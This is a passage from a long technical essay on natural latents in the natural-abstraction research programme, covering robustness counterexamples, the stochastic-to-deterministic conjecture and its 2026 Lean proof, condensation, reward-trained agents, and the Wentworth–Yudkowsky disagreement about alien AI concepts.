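An exact natural latent requires that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1 and that X₁ and X₂ be independent given that common value. On a grid with the values of X₁ along one side and the values of X₂ along the other, the combinations that occur must fall into separate blocks, with the rest of the grid empty and no correlation within any block. The natural latent is the label of the block.

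This fails with even a little noise. If any value of X₁ can occur with any value of X₂, however rarely, f₁ and f₂ can always match only if both are constant. The only redund is then a constant, which is a mediator only if the observables are independent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that typical distributions have no redund that is also a mediator, and neither does any pair of correlated Gaussian (bell-curve) variables in which neither determines the other.

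That essay relates natural latents to two older measures of what variables have in common. The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest redund. The documentation of dit, a software library for information theory, describes it as a game in which isolated players each see one variable and must all write down the same symbol every time, while making the symbols as varied as possible. Wyner's common information is the least information about the observables that a mediator can carry. The mutual information lies between the two, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. For the patches that report a gear's direction wrongly 10% of the time, the Gács–Körner common information is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.32 bits and Wyner's common information is 0.74 bits.

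*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a sequel, describes exact natural latents as "measure-zero objects", meaning that a distribution picked at random would essentially never have one. The patches with 1% noise have no exact natural latent, but the gear's direction comes within 0.08 bits of being one. The programme therefore depends on the errors being small in the cases people care about, which has to be tested for each system.

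### Agents that almost agree

The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign identical probabilities to the observables. Real agents never agree exactly, and an agent trained on reward might not predict the observables at all. Ideally, agents that nearly agree would have nearly the same natural latents.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. A million random bits, X₁, go into a cable, and a million bits, X₂, come out. If the cable works, X₂ is a copy of X₁, and the natural latent is the entire message. If it is broken, X₂ is unrelated noise, and the natural latent is empty. Alice gives the cable a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance (about one in a quadrillion) of being broken, and Bob gives it the same chance of working.

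The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the average amount of evidence per observation in favour of the distribution that generated it over the other. Here it is about 50 bits in either direction. Each agent's latent is natural in its own model to within about a billionth of a bit, yet Alice's latent contains a million bits about the observables and Bob's contains none. This mismatch can be made arbitrarily large relative to the divergence, so no general bound of the hoped-for kind exists.

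A reader of the post doubted that this was a defect, arguing that a single experiment can rule out one of two theories of the brain and should then change a researcher's concepts drastically, even if the paper reporting it is short. That seems right about Alice and Bob, who believe in different worlds. It also means that a small divergence does not by itself show that a person and a network share a concept. It is unclear whether the differences between their training data resemble the cable example.

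The agents can partly fix this problem by each building their latent by resampling the observables, as in Wentworth's earlier work. In the cable example, the contents of the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what any given value of the latent would imply about the observables. The post extends this result to a general bound that grows with the number of variables, and describes the bound as mediocre.

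Another version of the theory avoids the problem tiny mixtures cause for natural latents by assuming the agents are Solomonoff inductors. These are idealised predictors that consider every possible computer program and favour short ones. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* imagines two of them, a customer and a bartender. The customer points at one example of an unnamed kind of drink and gets another of the same kind, so the two must already divide drinks up in much the same way. No physical system can carry out Solomonoff induction, so this result applies to real agents only by analogy.

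### Where one observable ends and the next begins

Alice and Bob must also agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. The paper assumes they can find some shared way to divide up the world, such as into regions separated in space or time.

As with resampling, the answer depends on how the system is divided into observables. One roll of a die reveals very little about whether the die is loaded, so the bias is far from being a redund over single rolls. Five hundred rolls reveal a lot, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 each, which should give much better error bounds. Similarly, no single atom shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not a redund over atoms, though it may be one over larger pieces of the animal. Someone has to choose the size of the pieces, and Alice's guarantee covers only a Bob whose latent explains the correlation between the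 pieces she chose.

Some concepts describe a relation between the parts. The heights of two strangers are close to independent, so the natural latent between them is nearly empty and doesn't include which person is taller. If we instead treat the pair as a single observable and compare it with another, such as a later photograph of the same two people, the latent would include that fact. Natural latents can therefore capture relations, but only if the agents already share a division that keeps the related things together.

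### Translations that nobody can compute

If Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, a correct translation exists, but it could take any amount of time to compute. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and they add that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

Translating between two natural latents can be much harder in one direction than in the other, even when they carry the same information. Suppose that each observable displays the same two prime numbers, several hundred digits long and in increasing order, along with unrelated noise. Alice's latent is the pair of primes, and Bob's is their product. A product of two primes has only one factorisation, so his latent carries the same information as hers, and both are natural. Translating her latent into his takes one multiplication, but translating his into hers requires factoring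 his number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

According to Quanta Magazine, operations based on multiplication are candidates for what cryptographers call one-way functions. The reversible scrambling that Wentworth imagined an agent applying to its inputs would be a one-way permutation. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though much of modern cryptography assumes they do. If they do, Bob could run any sufficiently rich natural latent through one. The theorem would still apply to him, but Alice would have no practical way to read what he had stored.

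This objection is limited because Bob has to be able to use his latent. If his model can generate a plausible X₂ from Λᴮ, Alice can translate by running his model and applying her own f₂ to that X₂. In the exact case, every X₂ compatible with Bob's latent gives the same value of Alice's latent. The translation then takes only as long as generating X₂ and applying f₂. If Bob stored only the product, he would have to factor it himself to generate an X₂.

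He could still recognise an X₂ if shown one, by multiplying the two primes and checking whether the result matched his number. So the objection still applies fully to a system that checks or classifies observations without ever generating them. An agent that only turns observations into actions may be such a system.

Less exotic encodings can also make natural latents hard to find. *Towards building blocks of ontologies* notes that a world model may store the same information in different formats in different places. Anyone looking for a natural latent inside it then needs a representation that can adapt to all of these formats, even if each is easy to decode once identified.

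## What the programme has proved, withdrawn and tested

The theorems about natural latents concern deterministic latents, which are variables that either observable alone nearly determines. Wentworth and Lorell's original definition also allowed stochastic latents, which can contain randomness of their own that the observables need not determine. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. They announced a proof in August 2025 but had to withdraw it. Lorell posted a different proof a year later.

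### The label and its first bit

Suppose 32 coins are labelled 00000 to 11111, and the chance of heads rises in equal steps from 0 for the first coin to 1 for the last. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it 200 times and counts the heads (X₁), then flips the same coin another 200 times and counts again (X₂). The coin's label Λ is an exact mediator, because the two counts are independent given the label.

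Whether the label is also redundant depends on the definition. A deterministic natural latent requires each count alone to nearly determine the label, so H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) must be small. A stochastic one requires only that each count add little information about the label once the other is known, so I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) must be small. For a coin near the middle of the range, one count (200 flips) leaves about 2.2 bits of uncertainty about the label, and both counts (400 flips) leave about 1.7. The deterministic error is the full 2.2 bits, while the stochastic error is the difference, about half a bit. With a million flips per batch, either count would almost always identify the coin, and the two definitions would agree.

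The gap can be arbitrarily large, because each unrelated, unobserved coin toss added to Λ raises both deterministic errors by one bit but leaves the stochastic errors unchanged.

The first bit of the label records only whether the coin favours tails or heads. Like the median of Carol's flips, it is nearly a redund but a poor mediator. Keeping more bits of the label improves the mediation but weakens the redundancy.

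The conjecture implies that some compromise is always tolerable, as it is for Carol's coin. The exact bias has no mediation error, and a second batch of 1,000 flips narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, which reduces uncertainty by half a bit. The three stochastic errors therefore add up to about 1 bit. The deterministic summary with eight ranges has errors of 0, 0.35 and 1.2 bits, so its total error is only about one and a half times as large.

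The conjecture is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero, because any stochastic natural latent then amounts to the block label described earlier plus irrelevant noise, which one can discard. Only the approximate case, where the errors are nonzero, is difficult.

An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper used stochastic latents, and every guarantee in it came with what they called an "ugly and confusing caveat". Deterministic latents gave cleaner guarantees but seemed to cover fewer cases. The conjecture would remove that limitation, so in April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They wanted a bound on the deterministic error that shrank to zero along with the stochastic error, and they hoped it would be no more than two or three times the stochastic error.

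### A proof and its broken step

Four months later they announced that they had solved it themselves, with a factor of nine, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (the symbol ∃ means "there exists"). A reader's example helps to follow the argument. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs and whether the person in it has goose pimples. Suppose that either sign reveals nearly everything that both together would reveal about the temperature. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, though neither sign gives the exact number of degrees. The proof had three steps:

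1. Replace the temperature with a new value drawn at random from the temperatures that fit the state of the mirror. Given the mirror, the new value has no connection with the skin, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. A separate lemma was supposed to show that the other errors grow by at most a factor of nine.
2. Adjust the new latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. At such an optimum, any two values of the latent that can occur with the same state of the mirror make identical predictions about the skin. Merging them loses nothing, and what remains is a function of the mirror alone, roughly "temperatures at which it fogs" and "temperatures at which it doesn't".

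As another reader noted, the example works only if goose pimples set in at about the temperature where fogging does.

The broken step was in the lemma Wentworth and Lorell had published as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which don't obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence from distribution A to C can be large even when those from A to B and from B to C are small. Wentworth and Lorell tried to avoid this problem by first replacing the latent with a blank most of the time, which shrinks every error by the same factor. This was meant to make the distributions nearly identical, because the divergence is then close to a squared straight-line distance and ordinary geometry applies.

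But dilution doesn't make the distributions nearly identical in the sense required. Suppose one distribution gives an outcome the small probability z and another gives it z/1000. As z shrinks, the absolute difference vanishes, but the ratio stays at a thousand. The true divergence therefore stays at about three times the geometric estimate, and a more extreme ratio makes the estimate worse.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the problem while working through the proof to try to improve its bound. Their first counterexample had an error more than ten times the original, exceeding the claimed maximum of nine times, and with Lorell's help they found cases where the factor has no limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical searches and attributed them to rounding error. Gillen made the same assumption and spent a full day looking for the bug in his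 code.

Wentworth and Lorell soon put more than 80% on this being a fatal flaw for "a pretty big chunk of our theory", which now looks too pessimistic. The translation theorem and the results around it (that a mediator determines every redund, and that a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redund) start from a deterministic natural latent and do not depend on how it was obtained. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which predates the bounty, already proves minimality, maximality and uniqueness for such latents. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the first of the paper's theorems again using only the algebra of entropies. For a year, though, the programme lost its assurance that deterministic latents exist about as often as stochastic ones.

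### The search for a repair

The counterexamples sank the lemma but not the conjecture, since a different deterministic latent might still do the job. In November 2025 Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, described two that are always available. One is a constant, which both observables trivially determine. Its only error is the mediation error, I(X₁;X₂), because it explains none of the correlation. The other is a copy of one observable, say X₁. It mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₁|X₂), the uncertainty about the copy for someone who sees the other observable. The better of these gives a deterministic latent with error at most

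min[ I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁) ].

If each of two gear patches gives the wrong direction 1% of the time, copying one patch gives an error of about 0.14 bits. If each is wrong 10% of the time, copying gives an error of 0.68 bits, while using a constant, which records nothing, gives only 0.32, so the constant is better.

To finish the proof this way, Harwood and Gillen needed to show that no stochastic latent can do much better than this minimum. A reader later pointed out a counterexample with two long strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but the constant and the copy each have an error as large as half a string.

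Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, reported that they still had no general proof, but their numerical evidence was encouraging. For observables with two possible values, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three possible values, the worst reliable cases clustered around 1.79. The search becomes much harder as the number of values grows, because the optimiser gets stuck in local optima, so these results are weak evidence about observables with far more values, such as a gas or a photograph. Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof for two-valued observables that take each value half the time, but had yet to show that the latent they had found was globally rather than only locally optimal.

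They guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question in a year or two. It took seven months.

### The 2026 proof

Lorell posted the new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. He had them write it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small trusted program checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function Γ of the pair such that, for every latent Λ,

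I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ].

The left side adds up the deterministic errors of Γ, and the right side adds up the stochastic errors of Λ. The constant C is the same for every distribution, and Lorell's proof gives a value of 1771.

The argument is hard to outline because Lorell chose not to write it out in prose. He considered the machine's version unfit for human readers, and his next goals included a simpler proof and one that constructs Γ explicitly. A later, tighter version reportedly uses the maximal correlation of the two observables, which is the strongest correlation that any function of one can have with any function of the other.

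Lorell's proof is checked in Lean, which rules out the kind of mistake that invalidated the first attempt, provided that the formal statement means what its author intended. One reader had already written his own formal statement of the conjecture, without AI help, and connected the proof to it. This is a good check, and a much better one than the first proof had.

The bound is more worrying because its constant, 1771, is so large. A latent that records nothing always has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), the information that the observables share, so the bound adds nothing unless the stochastic errors total less than 1/1771 of that amount. Readers working with language models have since reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, but even 96 requires the errors to total less than about 1% of the shared information. Neither new constant helps with Carol's coin, whose batches share 3.9 bits and whose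 bias has a total error of about 1 bit. Lorell expects the true constant to lie between about 2 and 5. One reader has reported that it is at least 1.948, slightly above the worst ratio that Harwood and Gillen had found.

The theorem also bounds only the total error. Suppose a latent copies a gear patch's reading one time in ten and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is a tenth lower than a constant latent's, and its redundancy error is a tenth of a full copy's. Any deterministic latent that explains some of the correlation has at least the redundancy error of a full copy, so making a latent deterministic while holding its mediation error fixed isn't guaranteed to keep its redundancy error within a constant factor. A follow-up proof covers any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

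### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, and a complex scene might need many. In the earlier gear example, all three patches shared a direction but only two shared a temperature, so no natural latent existed across all three. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles this case.

The theory can be pictured as an information desk where each visitor asks one or more questions. The clerk answers from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to keep the fetched pile small whatever the visitor asks. Ordinary data compression minimises the total size of all the notebooks, so it allows a single dense notebook that the clerk must fetch every time. Condensation penalises that notebook because most visitors need only a little of it. It also penalises writing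 the same fact in two notebooks, because a visitor whose questions require both makes the clerk fetch that fact twice.

Formally, the questions are variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and each latent Y_A contributes to the variables in some set A. The score for a group of questions is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any of them, counting only the entropy each latent adds to the latents with wider reach. The score is never lower than the entropy of the group's answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every group of questions.

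In the gear example, each fact is an independent fair coin flip. One notebook holds the direction and carries tags for all three patches, another holds the temperature and carries tags for patches 1 and 2, and each patch has a notebook for its own jitter:

| Patches asked about | Notebooks fetched | Bits fetched | Entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | direction, temperature, one jitter | 3 | 3 |
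| 3 | direction, one jitter | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | direction, temperature, two jitters | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | direction, temperature, two jitters | 4 | 4 |
| all three | everything | 5 | 5 |

The remaining cases work out the same way, so this condensation is perfect. A single notebook with everything in it would require five bits for any question, and a separate complete notebook for each patch would require six bits for patches 1 and 2 together.

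Eisenstat's conditions for perfection closely resemble those for natural latents. Each latent must be recoverable from any one of the variables it contributes to, which is redundancy, and the latents must satisfy a set of independence conditions that play the role of mediation. Each theory can largely be translated into the other. Any natural latent becomes a condensation if it goes in a notebook tagged with every question and each observable gets its own notebook for the remaining information, though this doubles the error. Conversely, all the latents that contribute to more than one variable in a group together form a weak natural latent over that group, meaning one that can still be recovered when any one variable is left out. It is a full natural latent if the group has no finer structure, such as a temperature that only two of three patches share.

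If two agents each have a perfect condensation of the same variables, then each latent in one, taken together with all the latents of wider reach, determines and is determined by its counterpart in the other. For a single latent shared by all the variables, this reduces to the earlier result that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. But this agreement theorem requires both agents to have organised their information well, whereas the translation theorem only required Bob's latent to be a mediator, no matter how much extra information it carried.

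The agreement also doesn't extend to each notebook separately. In the second notebook, Alice might record "hot" or "cold", while Bob records whether "hot" and "clockwise" have the same truth value. Anyone who knows the direction can convert one record into the other, and both schemes score perfectly. Condensation therefore sorts information by how widely it applies but doesn't determine which variables express it, so the discreteness claim is as open as it was for speed and temperature.

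The correspondence is also less exact when the levels blend into one another. Eisenstat considers a random walk that one person summarises by recording its position at the halfway point, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another person does the same but divides the walk at slightly different times. No record in one scheme matches a single record in the other, but a few records from one scheme are enough to estimate each record in the other well. Eisenstat leaves open whether a closer match is possible. If many real systems are like this, different minds could share most of their information without having the same list of concepts.

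The theory depends heavily on there being several questions to answer. If there is only one, a single notebook containing the answer is a perfect condensation, and nothing forces the agent to organise the world into parts.

### Tests on trained networks

The numerical searches behind the conjecture tested theorems on small made-up distributions. Whether trained networks contain natural latents is a separate empirical question that has received much less work. By 2023 Wentworth had made only small checks, on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that there had been no major experiment. Wentworth was still looking for finite versions of his definitions then, which probably explains some of the delay.

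The natural latent conditions removed that excuse, since they give errors in bits for as few as two variables. Even so, the empirical case in the 2025 paper is indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that researchers find human-interpretable features inside language models and can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works, and that Minyoung Huh and colleagues found different networks converging on similar internal representations. These findings are some evidence for the universality claim, but none of them measures mediation or redundancy.

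They have proposed a more direct search, looking through a dataset for three variables that each mediate between the other two. Any one of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the others, and the conjecture would supply a deterministic relation to look for. This would test only the data, so a further step would be needed to connect any findings to a network's internals.

A direct test on a network would use two separate parts of its input, such as distant patches of an image, and a variable computed from its activations. Redundancy is fairly easy to test by training a classifier to predict the variable from each patch alone, since the classifier's average loss gives an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty about the variable. Testing mediation requires estimating how much information the patches still share once the variable is known. That estimate is a difference between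 the losses of two imperfect models, so it can be too high or too low, and for patches with thousands of pixels the error could easily be larger than the quantity being estimated. Probing studies of game-playing agents measure neither condition, because they test whether a network encodes a variable that the researcher chose.

No published experiment since 2023 seems to have measured both errors for a variable inside a trained network. None of the tests of the formalism described here involves an agent trained on reward.

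## From predicting observations to predicting reward: the argument step by step

Without experiments on reward-trained agents, the case that such agents learn natural latents rests on argument. Nobody seems to have written the argument out in full, but the remarks that Wentworth and Lorell make about why minds might converge suggest four premises:

1. The agent's environment contains natural latents.
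2. To earn high reward, the agent has to predict some of the observables that these latents link from others.
3. Its internal state must therefore mediate between those observables.
4. Its capacity is limited, so training favours the smallest mediator, which is the natural latent.

An agent trained to predict its observations satisfies the second premise automatically, because prediction is its training objective. For an agent trained on reward, this premise is an extra assumption and is often false. The other three premises are more likely to hold, though each needs some qualification.

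### Which observations?

A latent is natural relative to particular observables, and an agent has only the observables its sensors supply. *Abstractions are not Natural* raises the suspicion that, for any abstraction one system forms, somebody could build another system that observes the same world through different sensors and never forms it. For example, a system that can't detect blue light won't have a concept of blue, and a person born with much blurrier senses would lack many concepts that seem natural to everyone else.

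In *Natural abstractions are observer dependent*, a conversation that Martín Soto published, Wentworth agreed that observers with different sensory receptors could end up with different summaries. The subset claim is compatible with this, since the system that can't detect blue just learns fewer of the abstractions. Designers also choose an agent's sensors, so they can give it a view of the world much like their own.

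A reward-trained agent also affects what it observes, so its success can remove some of the variation that made an abstraction worth learning. For example, the controller that earns reward for holding a gear at 100 revolutions per minute changes how much the gear's speed varies. While the speed varies, it is a latent shared by any two patches of the gear. If the controller learns to hold the speed perfectly constant, every patch always shows 100, and the speed has zero entropy because it never changes. The theorems then guarantee nothing about how the controller represents speed, even though its whole job is to manage it. In practice, the speed varies early in training and after every disturbance, so the latent doesn't vanish altogether.

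The premise is easiest to satisfy in simulated environments, where a lot of reinforcement learning happens. A simulated maze seen from above has exactly the same walls in every frame, so any one frame is enough to recover the layout. Most physical systems have noise that rules out exact natural latents, but this maze does not.

### What a good predictor has to store

Suppose for now that the agent does have to predict its observations. Let X₁ be everything it has observed so far, X₂ what it will observe later, and M the activations of a hidden layer that the network computes from X₁. If M predicts the future as well as the full record does, then

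P(X₂|M) = P(X₂|X₁).

Anyone who knows M learns nothing more about the future from the past, so M is a mediator between X₁ and X₂. Since a mediator determines every redund, M must contain everything that can be learned both from the past alone and from the future alone. For example, if a gear's speed and temperature persist and the sensors show them, M must contain both.

Real predictors fall short of this, but the shortfall is measurable. A standard measure of prediction error is log loss, the average number of bits of surprise at what actually happens. The best achievable log loss is H(X₂|M) for a predictor that sees only the layer and H(X₂|X₁) for one that sees the full record. The difference between them is

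H(X₂|M) − H(X₂|X₁) = I(X₁;X₂|M),

which is exactly the mediation error in the theorem. A layer that allows predictions within 0.1 bits of the best possible therefore leaves at most 0.1 + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about any approximate redund of past and future. So the step from prediction to mediation is solid, and the guarantee degrades gracefully as the predictor gets worse.

The argument requires M to be the only route from the past to the prediction. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the network can use earlier inputs for each prediction, so no single set of activations has to carry all the information. The argument still applies to everything the network can use, taken together, but that may include the raw inputs, which trivially contain whatever they revealed.

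Some natural latents also never vary during an agent's life. In a comment on the conversation with Soto, Wentworth gives the example of the genome shared by a species of tree. It is a natural latent because most trees of the species are roughly independent of one another given the genome, and a moderate sample of trees is enough to estimate it. A network trained on only one such species would presumably store what it learned about the genome in its weights, because the genome doesn't change, so a search through the activations would miss it.

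### What limited capacity favours

The capacity premise is Wentworth and Lorell's informal argument that a system predicting through a narrow channel should keep only the smallest mediator. How much this favours the natural latent depends on how tight the limit is, and many trained networks have room to spare. A wide enough layer often preserves nearly everything in its input even with random, untrained weights, so finding a natural latent in a wide trained layer is weak evidence that training put it there. If the limit is very tight, the latent itself may not fit, and the agent then has to drop part of it. The theorem doesn't determine which part, since that depends on what the agent loses by dropping each piece.

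The other argument for convergence from Wentworth and Lorell applies to systems that must not depend on any single input. In *Take 5*, Charlie Steiner gives a reason to doubt that ordinary training produces such systems. He argues that once a network has found one way to solve a problem, training puts little pressure on it to find a second, because the second doesn't raise its score. He connects this to gradient starvation, in which the first useful feature a network learns removes the error signal that would have taught it others. A controller that can read the gear's speed from one sensor gains nothing by learning that three other sensors show it too. Learning this does help if the designer makes sensors fail at random during training, so training can make a system robust to losing an input but doesn't do so by default.

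### What a return predictor has to store

Reward-trained agents, unlike predictors, need not satisfy the premise about prediction. A simple controller can hold the gear at 100 revolutions per minute without forecasting anything, by pushing harder whenever the gear is too slow and easing off whenever it is too fast. Many agents do make forecasts, but they forecast their return rather than their observations. The consequences of forecasting return are derived here from the theorem and are not a result that Wentworth and Lorell have published.

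Replace the future observations X₂ with the future return G, and suppose that the layer M predicts the return as well as the full record does:

P(G|M) = P(G|X₁).

By the same reasoning as before, M mediates between the past X₁ and the return G, so it must determine every redund of the two. But such a redund has to be recoverable from G alone, and G is a single number computed from rewards. If the reward depends only on the gear's speed, and heat doesn't affect the speed, nobody can work out the temperature from the return. M can therefore leave the temperature out, even though the past and future sensor readings both show it. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no discounting, the redund can carry at most one bit, however much is on the screen.

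M would satisfy the equation exactly even if it contained only the forecast, meaning the probability of each possible return given what the agent has seen.

A value function requires even less, because it has to output only the expected return. Suppose that a green lamp always leads to a return of 0.5, and a red lamp leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both lamps have a value of 0.5. The lamp's colour is a redund of past and return, because the agent saw the lamp and a return of 0.5 occurs only after green. A layer that predicts the whole distribution of returns, as in some agents, must therefore contain the colour, but one that predicts only the mean can discard it and output 0.5 in both cases.

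This second layer is not a mediator. If the two lamps are equally likely, the past and the return still share one bit given M, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful about what M contains. A policy can also discard information by merging states that share a best action, such as the hiker's two clearings.

This argument covers only what a layer needs, and a layer may contain much more. The agent's memory also has to hold anything that will affect later rewards, such as a hint it will use in ten minutes, even if that information makes no difference to the expected return now. Reward-trained agents may therefore still represent their surroundings, but unlike predictors, they aren't guaranteed to, and a tight limit on memory can cause them to leave information out.

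### Two sensors and one bit of memory

For example, suppose sensor A on a gear shows two bits, W (whether the gear turns clockwise) and a (whether the metal near A is hot). Later, sensor B shows W again and a bit b (whether the metal near B is hot). All three bits are fair and independent. The agent sees A's output and can carry one bit of memory forward.

W is an exact natural latent between the two sensors because either reading alone determines W, and the two readings are independent given W. An agent predicting sensor B should store W, because once W is known, sensor A adds no information about B.

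Suppose first that the agent earns 1 for correctly reporting a at the end and 0 otherwise. If it stores a, it always earns 1. If it stores W, it has to guess, and it earns 0.5 on average. The best agent therefore forgets the natural latent completely. Given what it remembers, the sensors still share one bit, which is all they shared to begin with, so the mediation error is as high as possible even though the agent earns the maximum reward.

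Suppose someone picks one of B's two bits at random and asks the agent to guess it before seeing B. If the agent remembers W, it is always right about W and right half the time about b, so it earns 0.75 on average. If it remembers the bit a instead, it is right half the time about either bit and earns 0.5 on average.

| What the agent stores | Reward for reporting a | Reward for guessing a random bit of B |
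|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 |
| W | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The agent can also face a mix of the two tasks. If it has to report a with probability p and guess a bit of B otherwise, storing a earns 0.5 + 0.5p on average and storing W earns 0.75 − 0.25p. The two are equal at p = 1/3. When more than a third of the questions are about a, the agent should store a instead of W, even if most questions are about B.

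Storing a blend of the two bits never earns more than storing the better single bit. If the agent stores only whether the gear is both clockwise and hot, its reward is halfway between the rewards for storing W and storing a. All three rewards are equal at p = 1/3, and for any other p, storing one of the single bits earns more than storing the blend. This modestly supports discreteness, but the result depends on each question concerning only one bit. A reward for reporting whether the gear is both clockwise and hot would favour the blend.

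The same arithmetic applies to an auxiliary loss. If the agent earns 1 for reporting a, plus a bonus of λ for correctly guessing a random bit of B, it should store W only if λ is greater than 2. With a second bit of memory, the agent can store both a and W, so it no longer has to choose. An auxiliary loss therefore has most of its effect when the agent has spare capacity that it doesn't need for earning reward.

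The loss also has to have the right target. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers agents that choose among candidate abstractions by scoring how well each one predicts a target. In active inference, which derives perception and action from a single objective, the target is the agent's observations. The paper contrasts this with "enactive" agents, whose target is the value of their own actions. An agent can also use its own labels as the target, meaning the categories it assigns to states. A coarse abstraction that merges two states with different best actions can then outscore the true one under every policy, and the agent never discovers the mistake from the labels it generates by acting on that abstraction. In the extreme case, an abstraction that gives every state the same label always predicts the next label correctly. The bonus in the sensor example avoids this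 problem because its target is the actual reading of B.

A defender of the hypothesis could object that the reward is an observable too. If the agent always reports "hot", its reward reveals a, so a is a natural latent between sensor A and the reward, and the agent that stores a has learned a natural latent. But an agent with a different reward would have a different natural latent, so the defender can keep the term "natural latent" only by giving up the claim that many minds converge.

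### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth's better reply is that an agent's goals influence its concepts less than one might think. Soto had suggested to him that pressure is a useful abstraction only for someone who cares about large-scale patterns, and not for someone who cares about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth's answer, recorded in *Natural abstractions are observer dependent*, is that if the particle's position matters at a significantly later time, collisions will have scrambled it, and no realistic measurement made now predicts it better than pressure, temperature and volume do. The main exception he allows is a goal such as knowing the tenth most significant bit of the position. Nothing the agent can measure would help with that, so it has no use for any abstraction of the gas.

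His general principle is that agents don't choose which high-level variables to track. Their imprecise observations already limit them to a few summaries, and they can only choose to discard more. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects each goal to produce its own set of concepts. But it doesn't support the premise about prediction, because the agent that forgets W is only discarding more, as the principle allows. The bit a also survives until the agent needs it, so chaos gives the agent no reason to prefer W.

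So Wentworth needs a reason to think that the agents he cares about will discard little information. He argues that some goals reward general intelligence. He imagines a board game or video game whose players learn the winning conditions only late on. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources and information and to build general-purpose tools, since these will probably help whatever the conditions turn out to be. Such a player benefits from tracking many natural abstractions and picking up new ones quickly. The random question about sensor B is a little like this game, because the agent must decide what to remember before it knows what it will need. Wentworth expects any AI that is dangerous or highly useful to have this sort of intelligence and to already track the most broadly relevant abstractions, which he thinks probably include most general properties of humans.

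A reader of the conversation objected that two agents with the same potential goals may still pursue different actual ones, and will then learn different things. The reader also thought the gas was a misleading example, because it has only one natural set of variables, which is useful for almost any goal. A realistic environment might contain a huge number of equally natural abstractions at many levels of detail, and a limited agent would learn only a tiny fraction of them. Learning a new one later may also be hard if it builds on many others that the agent never learned.

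This seems right, and it makes convergence a matter of degree. Soto found Wentworth's expectation reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments for it. He also suggested defining a natural abstraction as a good summary on average, for most observers and goals, but noted that this definition wouldn't be much use if abstractions differed a lot between them. The board game makes it plausible that sufficiently varied goals force an agent to learn about its world. How varied the goals must be is partly a mathematical question, and training on one fixed reward may provide much less variety than is needed.

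### Yudkowsky's expectation of alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects much less convergence than Wentworth does. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

Wentworth quoted this passage in a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, in which he tried to trace their many disagreements about AI to one underlying difference. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis failed badly enough, a faithful translation of a human concept into an AI system's own terms might be so long that it wouldn't fit in the system. People could then neither give the system reliable instructions nor make much sense of its internals. Wentworth said he would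 find a 99% probability of doom reasonable in that case. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at perhaps 10–20%.

One reader objected that a system with concepts this alien couldn't understand human science either, and would have to work out physics from scratch by slow experiment. This is a fair objection to the extreme version, especially for systems that learn from human text.

Yudkowsky's reply to the post was more graded. He expects some overlap with human concepts in the "purely predictive aspects of the natural world", and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects more mismatch in concepts about affordances (what an agent can do with things) and actions. He thinks the largest differences will be in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", since an AI may have no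 notion of effort. He counts human values among the reflective concepts. Martin Randall, commenting on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, noted that this is much milder than the 2022 statement, but cautioned that neither perfectly expresses what Yudkowsky believes.

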